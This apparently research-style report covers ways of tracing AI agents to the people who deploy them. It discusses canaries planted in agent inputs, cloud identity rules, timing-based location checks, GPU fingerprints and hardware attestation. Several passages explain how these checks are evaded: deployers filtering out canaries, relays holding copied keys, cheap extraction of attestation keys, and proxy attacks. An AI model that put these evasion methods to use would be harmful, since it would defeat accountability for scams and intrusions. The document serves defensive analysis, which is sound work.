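The tests covered three kinds of agent. For conversations, a language model wrote 200,000 exchanges of twelve turns each. The researchers had a model rewrite some of the human's turns so that each showed one of 30 writing patterns. The agent has to read those turns to reply, so the patterns reach the vendor.

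They marked 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, as if a scraping agent were collecting them. The semantic canaries were characteristics such as reading like a local business or hobby site.

The third agent tried to break into fifteen practice websites and find the "flag" hidden in each. One session was one attempt at one site. The researchers used the same list of canaries as for web pages and left intact the links and forms the agent needed.

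Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly against deployers who did not resist. A search found every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier that the practice sites had sent. On ordinary web pages, the main risk was that the agent's own software would drop the canary before the model read the page. Canaries in visible text survived best. Even when another model extracted the content first, the eight best placements each survived more than 60% of the time.

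Semantic canaries produced more errors. These are the results with five planted canaries:

| Setting | Canaries that had to match | Marked inputs found | Unmarked inputs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more marked inputs. When all five canaries had to match, false matches on web pages fell to 2.0% and recovery fell to 86.3%. Planting more canaries eases this trade-off. With nine planted in a conversation and six required to match, the false-match rate was 0.20% and recovery was 79.0%.

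The figures for conversations and web pages are based on about 180,000 unmarked conversations and 200,000 unmarked pages. Those for hacking sessions are much rougher, because the false-match rate comes from 150 sessions and the recovery rate from 28 marked ones, of which 27 were recovered. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier had more text to work with. Chocron and colleagues ran no comparison at equal length, so part of the measured recovery may be due to length. None of the tests used a vendor's live logs, where sessions are more varied than twelve-turn synthetic chats.

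### Results when the deployer resists

A deployer who expects canaries can try to keep them from reaching the vendor, which makes lexical canaries unreliable. The tests of semantic canaries included deployers who didn't know which properties might be in use and others who knew the whole list but not the secret choice. The table shows the share of marked inputs that the vendor still found, using the same thresholds as before.

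| Setting | No resistance | Deployer doesn't know the list | Deployer knows the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking sessions | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Tracing works least well on conversations, which scams depend on. Planting nine canaries and requiring only two of them raised recovery to 92% against a deployer who knew the list, but a threshold that low also flags many more innocent sessions.

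A deployer who resists tracing also makes the agent less effective. In separate runs with six canaries, the hacking agent solved 17% of its challenges when its deployer resisted, compared with 39% otherwise. With seven canaries, the rate fell from 31% to 9%. In conversations with nine canaries, resistance removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages the agent received. Chocron and colleagues did not measure these effects for the five-canary results in the table, so the resistance that cut recovery to 19.2% may have harmed the agent's performance less.

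A deployer who also knew how many canaries were in use, and how many had to match, could prevent every match. At strict thresholds, this meant giving up 84.0% of ordinary conversations, 45.9% of ordinary web pages or 42.7% of ordinary hacking sessions. Losses like these would hurt a scammer who depends on reaching many people, but an intruder with a single valuable target might accept them.

### What a match is worth

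The vendor tests every session in the window, so even a 1.5% false-match rate can flag many unrelated sessions. If 10,000 sessions were active and one belonged to the agent, the test would wrongly flag about 150 others on average.

| Threshold for conversations | Chance of finding the right session | Innocent sessions that also match | Chance that any one candidate is the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
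| 3 of 5 | 96.4% | About 150 | About 0.6% |
| 6 of 9 | 79.0% | About 20 | About 4% |

At the web-page threshold of four out of five, about 1,060 innocent sessions would match. Asking more vendors also adds false matches. If the authorised party asks five vendors with 10,000 active sessions each, about 100 innocent sessions would match in total even at the stricter threshold for conversations, and four of the five vendors would have only innocent matches.

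A vendor that suspended every matching account would therefore punish many innocent customers for each guilty one. Chocron and colleagues instead compare the output to an alert from an intrusion-detection system, a list short enough for people to review, and they want the threshold to depend on how much harm a false match could do. A match on semantic canaries is enough reason to preserve a session's log before it expires and have somebody read it, but by itself it is far too weak to justify suspending an account or giving a customer's name to the police.

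The review can be quick because the vendor can check much more than the canaries. The carrier's log records when each request arrived. Unlike most of the other candidates, the right session should contain model replies from about those times that call for the same requests. It will probably contain the carrier's domain name too.

If the authorised party can reach the agent again, it can also plant a new random selection and repeat the search. If false matches were independent, about two of the 150 innocent candidates would match a second time, and the right session would match both times in 93% of cases. In practice, false matches are not fully independent, because a company whose support agent deals with angry callers all day may match again for the same reason.

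A long random reference number is stronger evidence, because it will almost never appear in an unrelated session by chance. But it shows only that the session received the error page. If a search engine's crawler or a customer's shopping assistant was shown the same number, its session will match too. The site should therefore give each visitor a different number and record which one went to the address causing the trouble.

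### Why watermarks and fingerprints stop at the model

Watermarking is a possible alternative. In the common version, the model's software divides the vocabulary into two lists before generating each token and makes the model favour one of them. A detector uses the same rule to recreate the lists and counts the tokens from the favoured ones. If a text contains far more of them than chance would explain, it probably came from that model.

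Model fingerprinting identifies a model from its responses to chosen questions or from a signal built into it. With either method, the carrier could learn which vendor to contact, but it couldn't distinguish the freight company from the vendor's other customers, because they all use the same model. Chocron and colleagues note that both methods read a signal that comes out of the model. Accounts exist only in the vendor's records, so the injured party needs to send in a signal that the vendor can look up there.

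In principle, a vendor could give every account its own watermark. That might help with scam messages, which contain plenty of text, but it would do little for the carrier, which received thousands of nearly identical requests with almost no generated text in them.

### Agents whose models run on the deployer's own machines

If the deployer runs a downloaded model on its own machines, no vendor receives the canary, so Chocron and colleagues leave such agents out of scope. They include open models that a company hosts for customers, because the calls still go through that company and it can log them.

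They argue that the limitation matters less than it seems, because even serious attackers rent their models. They cite a suspected Chinese state group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets, and a lone attacker who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. These cases show that capable attackers use hosted models, but how many don't is unknown, since attacks that leave no trace at a vendor are harder to discover. Routine canary searches would also give attackers another reason to switch to their own models.

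If the deployer rents the hardware for its model, an investigator can still look for the agent through the cloud provider's records.

### From an account to a legal person

The vendor may know an account holder only by an email address and a payment card, both of which could be stolen. Banks must verify customers' identities before opening an account, a practice known as "know your customer". The US government has proposed similar checks for cloud companies.

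The Department of Commerce published its proposal on January 29, 2024. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) explains that it would carry out a 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and a later one on AI. The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service", which broadly means renting out servers, storage and networks. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), US providers would have two main duties. They would have to run a programme for identifying foreign customers, which would also apply to their foreign resellers, and report transactions in which a foreign customer might train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Fortune (2024) reported that providers would have to reveal foreign customers' names and network addresses.

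The public could comment until April 29, 2024, and Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules before the end of that year, but none were issued. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a March 2025 copy, lists the rule as proposed and not finalised. In 2026, VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* still described the final rule as unpublished and noted that providers would have a year to comply after publication. VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it has no obvious reason to understate the rule's progress.

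In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act to stop China from renting advanced chips that it is not allowed to buy. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Department of Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

Neither proposal was written for tracing agents. The 2024 rule would help when a foreign deployer rents a virtual machine from a US provider, because the provider would have checked the customer's identity. The reporting duty wouldn't apply to the price agent, which uses a model but doesn't train one. US customers wouldn't be covered. A vendor that sells access to a model but doesn't rent out machines doesn't clearly fit the definition of infrastructure.

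Identity checks also identify only the person who opened the account. If a thief runs an agent with a copied API key, the account records show the real customer's verified name. Or the account may belong to a software company that runs agents for hundreds of clients through a single key. If the freight company were one of those clients, the vendor's search would lead the carrier to the software company, which would then have to find the right client in its own launch records.

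## Checking a claimed location by timing replies

The carrier in Chile knows that its unwanted requests come from a Brazilian address, but an internet address only tells other machines where on the network to send a reply. Most sites estimate a client's location by looking up its address in a database that pairs addresses with places. *Internet Location Verification* (Abdou, 2015) notes that a client can defeat this lookup with a virtual private network (VPN), which passes its traffic through a server somewhere else. The carrier would then see only the VPN server's address. The databases can also be wrong even when nobody is disguising a location, for example when a cloud provider moves a block of addresses to another region.

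The freight company has a similar problem, because it has only its provider's word that its virtual machine is in Frankfurt. It can check the location without relying on the provider's labels by timing replies, because no signal travels faster than light.

### How a reply time limits the distance

A landmark server is a server at a known place that measures how long another machine takes to answer. To check the virtual machine in Frankfurt, it would do the following:

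1. The landmark picks a new random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the machine.
2. The machine signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark checks the signature with the machine's public key and works out how long the round trip took.
4. It converts that time into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in empty space. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

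distance ≤ (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A machine that answers a landmark in Frankfurt in 4 ms is therefore within 2 ms × 200 km/ms = 400 km of it. The machine cannot be in Singapore, which is about 10,000 km from Frankfurt, because a reply from there would take at least 100 ms.

The challenge has to be random and the reply has to be signed, so that a client can't prepare a valid reply before the challenge arrives. Network tools usually time replies with pings, short test messages that nobody signs, and Abdou shows that a dishonest client can make these delays look longer or shorter than they are. A client that can predict the next ping can send its answer early.

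The machine is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues and signing takes time. Subtracting the usual signing time from the reply time isn't safe, since a dishonest owner might have a faster way to sign. The formula uses the speed of signals in fibre, but radio signals travel through air faster, at almost 300 km per millisecond. If the owner might have a private radio link, the safe limit for a 4 ms reply is 600 km.

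### Narrowing the area with several landmarks

Amsterdam, Brussels and Zurich are all within 400 km of Frankfurt, so the 4 ms reply doesn't show that the machine is in Germany. Using more landmarks can narrow the area, because the machine has to be inside every circle. The times in this example are invented.

| Landmark | Round trip | Maximum distance | Cities it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 4 ms | 400 km | Singapore, Paris |
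| Berlin | 5 ms | 500 km | Amsterdam, Brussels, Zurich |
| Munich | 4 ms | 400 km | Hamburg |
| Cologne | 2 ms | 200 km | Pilsen |

After the first three measurements, the machine could still be in Pilsen, in the Czech Republic. The fourth rules out everywhere outside Germany. One nearby landmark can narrow down a location more than several distant ones. A single reply to the Frankfurt landmark within 1 ms would have been enough to place the machine in Germany, because everywhere within 100 km of Frankfurt is in Germany.

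An owner can make a machine look farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it look nearer. A delay of 10 ms adds 1,000 km to every limit, and the circles still contain the machine's true position. A fast reply therefore proves that the signer is close, while a slow one may come from a distant machine, a busy network or an owner who is stalling. The landmark can remove much of the accidental delay by repeating the measurement and keeping the fastest result.

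Some systems narrow the area by learning how long replies normally take over a given distance, but they can no longer guarantee that the machine is inside it. In *GeoFINDR* (Ider and Laurent, 2025), replies that reached one landmark after about 20 ms came from machines between 250 and 1,100 km away, while the physical limit is 2,000 km. An estimate based on normal speeds can also place a machine too near if its replies travel faster than normal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns that an owner could use dark fibre, meaning private optical cable, to shorten the delay and make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Dark fibre can be faster than the ordinary internet, but its signals still obey the physical limit.

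### Relays and copied keys

The measurement locates whatever holds the private key. Suppose the provider secretly moves the freight company's machine to Singapore and leaves a small relay in Frankfurt. If the relay forwards each challenge to Singapore, the reply takes more than 100 ms and the check fails. But if the provider has copied the key to the relay, the relay signs the challenge itself and answers in 4 ms. Every landmark then receives a fast, valid reply, and the check passes even though the company's machine is in Singapore.

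The provider can get the same result without copying the key by leaving it in Frankfurt and moving only the agent's work. A security chip such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) can make the key hard to copy, but somebody still has to show that the chip and the agent are in the same machine.

Abdou proposes a defence against VPN services that might answer for many clients at once. Each client has to solve a small computing puzzle during the check, so a relay with too many clients falls behind, and the delay exposes it. The puzzle wouldn't expose a provider that runs one relay for one machine. The landmarks need protection too, because an attacker who controls one can make it report false times.

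### Identifying a chip by its manufacturing differences

Much of the recent work on timing concerns AI chips rather than virtual machines, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and wants to know when smugglers move them. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that the security features on Nvidia's AI chips were not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. A chip's owner can take it apart and, with laboratory tools such as a focused ion beam, might extract its signing key, put the key in a decoy and move the real chip elsewhere.

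In May 2026 they proposed identifying the chip, a GPU (graphics processing unit), by small differences that arise during manufacturing. A GPU contains many processing units that work in parallel. In each round of the test, one thread from every unit tries to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which the threads reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the record of many rounds forms the fingerprint. A starting number, called a seed, determines which threads take part and how long each waits.

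Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A landmark would later send the chip one unused seed and check the fingerprint and the time it took to arrive. Since each seed is used only once, the owner can't replay an old answer.

Tee and Happel tested the idea on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, running each of two seeds ten times per chip, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as references and matched each of the other two to its closest reference.

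| Method | Correct chip identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

One run therefore picked the wrong chip about once in 80 attempts. The matching was easier than a real check would be, because the right answer was always among 24 known chips. A landmark would also have to reject an unregistered decoy and tell apart the chips in a much larger fleet. Tee and Happel say they still need to test more chips and find out whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes.

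A harder problem is that the test is too slow, for now, to locate a chip, though it is a promising way to recognise one. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, hundreds of times longer than a round trip within Germany. If an owner made the test run 1% faster, the 29 ms saved would be enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that owners might optimise the program or overclock the chip (run it above its normal speed). They suggest developing many different tests so that an owner can't prepare for all of them.

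### Measured accuracy for cloud machines

GeoFINDR is a program that a customer runs inside a virtual machine to check where the machine is. Its landmarks are about 850 servers in RIPE Atlas, a public network that constantly measures delays between its own members. The program works as follows:

1. It chooses landmarks spread around the place where the provider claims the machine is, and pings them.
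2. For each of these, it looks up which other RIPE Atlas servers get replies after a similar delay.
3. It assumes that the servers that come up most often are near the machine, and calculates a central point between them, weighted by delay.
4. It starts again from that point, and stops when two successive estimates are no more than a set distance apart, 100 km in the main test.

Ider and Laurent tested GeoFINDR on a computer at their campus in Evry, 25 km south of Paris. They gave it one true location and 23 false ones, including Berlin, Tokyo and Buenos Aires. They then repeated the test without the landmarks around Paris, which left the nearest ones in Reims and Tours, 135 and 185 km away.

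| Landmarks near Paris | Claimed location | Average error | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | True | 22.1 km | 34 seconds |
| Yes | False | 22.4 km | 87 seconds |
| No | True | 303.8 km | 397 seconds |
| No | False | 164.3 km | 244 seconds |

An error of about 22 km is good compared with two earlier methods for locating cloud servers, which had average errors of 88.5 and 139 km in their own tests. But GeoFINDR needs nearby landmarks. Without them, only four of the 24 estimates came within 50 km of the computer.

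Ider and Laurent emphasise that GeoFINDR could still detect false claims without the nearby landmarks, but this is less impressive given that the false locations were on average 3,400 km away. When the claim was true, GeoFINDR's estimate was still 304 km from Evry. GeoFINDR treats a gap of more than 100 km as evidence of a false claim, so it would have wrongly flagged an honest provider.

All these results come from tests in which one computer on a campus network stood in for a virtual machine. The design assumes that the provider lies and may own dark fibre, but Ider and Laurent left tests of dark fibre and VPN tunnels for later. GeoFINDR also relies on ordinary unsigned pings. A provider that controls the machine's network could intercept them and answer in the landmarks' place, so the result can give a customer reason to question the provider but isn't proof of the machine's location.

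### Location software for AI chips

Many advanced AI chips already have much of what a signed timing check needs, because they contain a unique key for attestation. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the check has worked on Nvidia's H100 chip. They estimate that developing the firmware, the chip's built-in software, would cost less than $1 million, and a network of landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Google's parent company Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

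Nvidia's own system, Fleet Intelligence, began as optional software for customers. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs and combines reply times with other server data (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

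Estimates of how precisely timing can locate a chip vary. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* (2025) reports that Tim Fist, a former engineer, expected timing to identify the country a chip is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Even 20-mile accuracy would not reliably distinguish a data center in Singapore from one just across the water in Malaysia.

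Timing also can't locate a chip that is switched off, in a warehouse or on a ship. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend combining it with inspections and a registry of where each chip should be. Inspections have weaknesses too. In 2026, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors replica servers with copied serial-number stickers, after the real ones had gone to China. The replicas didn't work, so they could not have signed a challenge.

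### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location checks on exported AI chips. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

By July, lawmakers were trying to add the Act and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills, giving congressional leaders the last approval they needed to include them, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day. The text of the defence bill was due within days, but Congress had not yet voted on it, so the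 Act was not law.

The committee's version gives the Department of Commerce a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that the department could choose from about four options, and timing replies is only one of them. It could instead accept periodic audits at the customer's site. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the bill, presents this flexibility as an advantage for chips with no internet connection. Rehman, a blogger who wants stricter rules, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so an owner could prepare for the visit. Rehman also considers a year too long to wait.

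The main dispute is over whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that "of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that independent experts agreed with Foster in 2025 that the technology was available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it.

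Trade associations also want the technology validated at global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety calls this a Catch-22, because validation at that scale requires deploying the technology first. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad has since weakened the claim that such tracking is infeasible. But a large installation among cooperative customers doesn't show how well the software would work against a smuggler who extracts keys or builds relays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against physical tampering as an open problem, along with privacy and cost. The evidence that tracking is feasible is therefore strong for routine checks on honest owners but much weaker for determined smugglers.

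Some opponents fear that location features could hide remote controls. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft bill does not require a "kill switch" and excludes consumer hardware.

### From a chip's location to an agent

A location check on an AI chip locates the hardware that runs the model. In the freight example, it could confirm that the vendor's chips are in Sweden. It wouldn't locate the runtime in Frankfurt or the sandbox in Brazil, because neither needs an AI chip. An agent could therefore move its runtime to another continent without changing the result.

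The check doesn't identify the agent either. One chip may process calls from many customers at once, and a large model may run across dozens of chips. To connect the price agent to particular chips, the vendor would need a log of which chips processed each call. A customer that pays extra to keep its model calls in the United States could then compare the vendor's claim with the measured location of those chips. Without the log, the customer would learn only that the vendor has some chips in the country.

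Chip location could help more when a deployer runs a downloaded model on its own chips, since no vendor then has a record of the calls. If chips registered in Malaysia failed their checks, an investigator would have a reason to visit the site. But the registry would list the company that bought the chips, and that company might have rented them to somebody else. Smaller models can also run on consumer hardware, which the bill leaves out.

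To locate the runtime itself, the freight company would have to time replies from the virtual machine in Frankfurt. The machine would need a signing key for this, but the provider can copy a key stored as an ordinary file inside a virtual machine.

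## Proving location with hardware attestation

A confidential virtual machine gives the agent runtime a safer place to keep a signing key. The processor encrypts the machine's memory, so the provider's own software can't read the key and copy it to a relay. Intel's version is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor can also sign a statement, called a quote, about the software running inside. But the freight company can't determine from the quote whether the processor is in Frankfurt.

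### What the processor signs

An Intel quote consists mainly of measurements, which are hashes of the software the machine has loaded. One register, MRTD, covers the machine's initial state, and up to four more, RTMR 0 to 3, cover what loads afterwards. The software inside the machine can also fill a 64-byte field in the quote, often with a nonce, a random number that the verifier has just chosen. The quote is signed with a key that Intel certifies.

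*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a comparison by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives an example of how little an attestation quote reveals about location. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential machines, so the employee could run it on a TDX machine in a basement and get a quote that looked just like one from a Google data center. Google has since added a way to tell the two apart.

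The gap is widest for people outside the company. The freight company at least has a contract with its provider, but a carrier that sends confidential rates to the price agent sees only an API and cannot learn who hosts the machine behind it.

### Physical attacks on attestation keys

How far anyone should trust the quote also depends on where the machine is. Intel and AMD designed these machines to resist hostile software and some passive physical attacks, such as removing memory chips and reading them, but their designs don't cover attackers who tamper with running hardware.

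Such tampering has become cheap. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes extracting attestation keys from Intel servers whose security status was fully up to date, using second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Anyone with an extracted key can sign a quote for any software on any computer, and the quote will pass every normal check. Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation for confidential AI computing while running the workload unprotected.

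Intel has indicated that a processor update can't fix the problem. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP isn't meant to stop physical attacks.

The attacker needs physical access to the server, however, which is hard to get in a guarded data center and easy for someone who owns the machine. A quote is therefore much stronger evidence if the verifier also knows that the processor is in a guarded building. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have responded by checking location or accepting only listed processors.

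### Linking the processor to the provider's TPM

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It combines Intel's quote with a second quote from a TPM, the chip that stores measurements of a server's software and signs them. By issuing the TPM's certificate, the cloud provider vouches that the chip is in one of its data centers.

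Checking the two quotes separately doesn't prove that they came from the same machine. A dishonest operator could run the confidential machine at home, rent a server in a real data center, and forward every TPM request to that server. Both quotes would still be genuine. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match proxy attack.

The threat is greatest when a customer rents a whole physical server and runs confidential machines on it for other people, because that customer controls the host software. For this case, the protocol works as follows:

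1. When the server starts, it records its firmware and host operating system in the TPM's registers 0 to 7. An Intel feature called TXT then records the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the virtual TPM, or vTPM, in registers 17 and 18. A vTPM is a software version of the chip that serves one virtual machine.
2. The vTPM creates a signing key that works only while registers 17 and 18 hold approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the matching public key, which links the vTPM to the chip that the provider certified.
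3. The confidential machine puts a hash of the vTPM's public key in its Intel quote.
4. The verifier checks both signatures, the nonce, the certificates and the hash of the key. It also checks that the two sets of measurements agree.

The last comparison is possible because Intel and the vTPM separately measure the same virtual machine as it starts.

| What they measure | vTPM registers | Intel registers |
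|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | 0 | MRTD |
| Firmware data and settings | 1 and 7 | RTMR 0 |
| Operating system kernel and boot settings | 2 to 5 | RTMR 1 |
| Applications | 8 to 15 | RTMR 2 |

A TPM hashes each new measurement together with the register's old value, so the final value depends on all the measurements and their order. Several vTPM registers correspond to one Intel register, so their values won't match even on a machine nobody has tampered with. The verifier, or a program inside the confidential machine, has to recalculate what each register should contain from the log of measurements.

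Usually, the provider runs the host software and the vTPM. The customer can still make the same comparison but must trust the provider to set up the vTPM's key correctly. Rezabek and colleagues accept this weaker guarantee because a provider caught cheating would lose far more business than it could gain.

### What the proof covers

Rezabek and colleagues also analyse the protocol formally. They define an ideal confidential machine that can truthfully report that it is in the provider's data center. They then argue that no outside observer could distinguish the real protocol from this ideal machine, even if an attacker controls all the host software. In the formal version, the Intel quote contains this value:

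binding value = H(vTPM's public key, nonce)

If the verifier accepts the evidence, the confidential machine and the vTPM must be on the same physical server. This assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, that Intel's processor and the TPM work as designed, and that nobody tampers with the hardware. The published proof is a sketch, and one step relies on a conjecture from the framework the proof uses.

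Comparing measurements can't identify a machine, because two servers with the same software produce the same values. An attacker could therefore run identical software at home and in the data center. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the locked key still defeats the attack, since the key works only on a server in the approved state. But locking the key to a server doesn't by itself stop someone from forwarding a request to that server. The defence also needs host software that rejects requests made for a virtual machine running elsewhere, and a verifier should check that the software does this before approving it.

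Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) add in *Mind the Gap* that limits on reply times can expose long relays. But a vTPM takes about 300 milliseconds to produce a quote, so the few extra milliseconds for a relay between neighbouring countries would be hard to notice.

### The Google Cloud prototype and its speed

Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype on Google Cloud, the only one of five providers they compared that supported both arrangements with Intel TDX. AWS did not offer TDX. AMD's processors lack the registers for software that loads after launch, so DCEA doesn't yet work on them. Arm's design has suitable registers, but Rezabek and colleagues knew of no widely available hardware that used it.

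They timed each part over 500 runs.

| Part | Google Cloud virtual machine | Physical server |
|---|---|---|
| TPM or vTPM quote | 0.3 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
| Intel quote | 0.05 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Comparison | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Total | About 0.6 seconds | About 1.9 seconds |

The paper's headline figure of 0.6 seconds and the total for a physical server are both estimates. The researchers added up parts they had timed separately, and used a similar task in place of the real comparison. Even two seconds is short for a check that runs once when an agent starts, or once an hour when its certificate is renewed.

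A verified result shows that the machine is in one of a particular provider's data centers, but not necessarily which one. The vTPM's certificate often lists the region and zone, and a verifier that needs to know the country has to rely on that entry.

### Looking up the processor in the provider's records

Google now offers a simpler check. Each Intel processor has a unique identifier, which appears in the certificate that comes with its quote. Google publishes a registry of the processors in its confidential hosts. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how a customer can use it:

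1. The customer chooses a nonce and gets a quote from the virtual machine.
2. A program checks Intel's signatures and the nonce.
3. The program looks up the processor's identifier in the registry. The record gives the location of the host and the date when Google last issued its attestation certificates. In the guide's example, the location is "us-central1" and the date is February 17, 2026.
4. The program calculates a hash of the customer's project number, the zone and the virtual machine's ID, and checks that the quote contains the same hash.

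The last step is especially useful for tracing an agent. If the freight company used this service and ran each agent instance in its own virtual machine, it could match the ID in the quote to that instance's launch record. One piece of evidence would then link a particular run of the price agent to a processor and a place.

Flashbots, a blockchain software company whose researchers worked on DCEA, has added Google's check to its verification software. It would prefer a method any provider could adopt, and favours Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements. With these, a provider signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, and the verifier checks that the machine's identifier matches the one in the quote.

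*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a format for endorsements that prove who owns a platform. The format includes the owner's name but has no field for a location, so these endorsements can't prove where the platform is. Intel's software makes each endorsement valid for five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to revoke one early. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter validity periods.

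The long validity period matters because a machine can be moved after it is endorsed. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a dishonest data center operator who removes an endorsed machine from the building. The machine still passes the location check until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its records. With the default setting, a server removed after one year could keep passing for four more years.

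According to the Ritual employee, Microsoft's certificate for the vTPM shows that a machine is running in Azure, but the processor's own measurement covers Microsoft's intermediate software instead of the customer's operating system. AWS signs one document showing both what software is running and that AWS is running it. This is easy to check, but the customer has to trust AWS for everything.

### Sealing a location reading together with the software

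A company that doesn't want to rely on a provider's records can measure the location with a sensor. *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft from June, proposes putting the sensor's reading and the software measurements under one TPM signature. The draft is an individual proposal by engineers from JPMorgan Chase, Intel, Oracle and three other organisations. It expires on December 15, 2026 unless they renew it.

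The evidence comes from several parties:

| Claim | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|
| The TPM is genuine | The TPM's manufacturer, in a certificate |
| The firmware and operating system are unmodified | The TPM's registers |
| The helper that hands out workload identities is unmodified | A hash of the helper program |
| The machine is at this position | A satellite receiver or a mobile modem |
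| The mobile network sees the device at this position (optional) | The mobile operator, in a signed statement |
| These software versions and this zone are acceptable | The company's administrator |
| The evidence is fresh | The party that will rely on the result, which sends a nonce |

The host combines seven items into one hash:

sealed value = H(TPM's public key, sensor hash, location hash, privacy setting, nonce, time, helper hash)

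The TPM signs this value together with its registers. The verifier hashes the items it received and compares the result with the signed value. If somebody has replaced the location with one from another machine, the hashes differ and the verifier must reject the evidence.

The nonce stops the host from reusing an old quote. Suppose the freight company's server was in Frankfurt on Monday and somebody moved it to Singapore on Tuesday. Monday's quote has a valid signature and lists Frankfurt as the location, but it doesn't contain Tuesday's nonce. The nonce doesn't limit how far away the server can be, because nobody times the reply.

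The mobile operator's statement lacks this protection because, in the current draft, the operator signs only the location data, not the nonce, the time or the TPM's key. An old statement with the same coordinates would still pass the signature check, so a verifier that needs an up-to-date statement should ask the operator directly.

If all the checks pass, the company's identity server can issue the helper a certificate that records the result. Krishnan and colleagues suggest this for AI agent platforms, which could withhold credentials for sensitive operations from any machine outside the approved zone. They recommend marking the entry that holds the result as critical, so that services unable to process it reject the certificate. If the helper used the certificate outside the company, any carrier that hadn't updated its software would reject it too.

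### Proving "inside the zone" without coordinates

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it. In the draft, the statement is that the machine's coordinates lie inside an approved zone.

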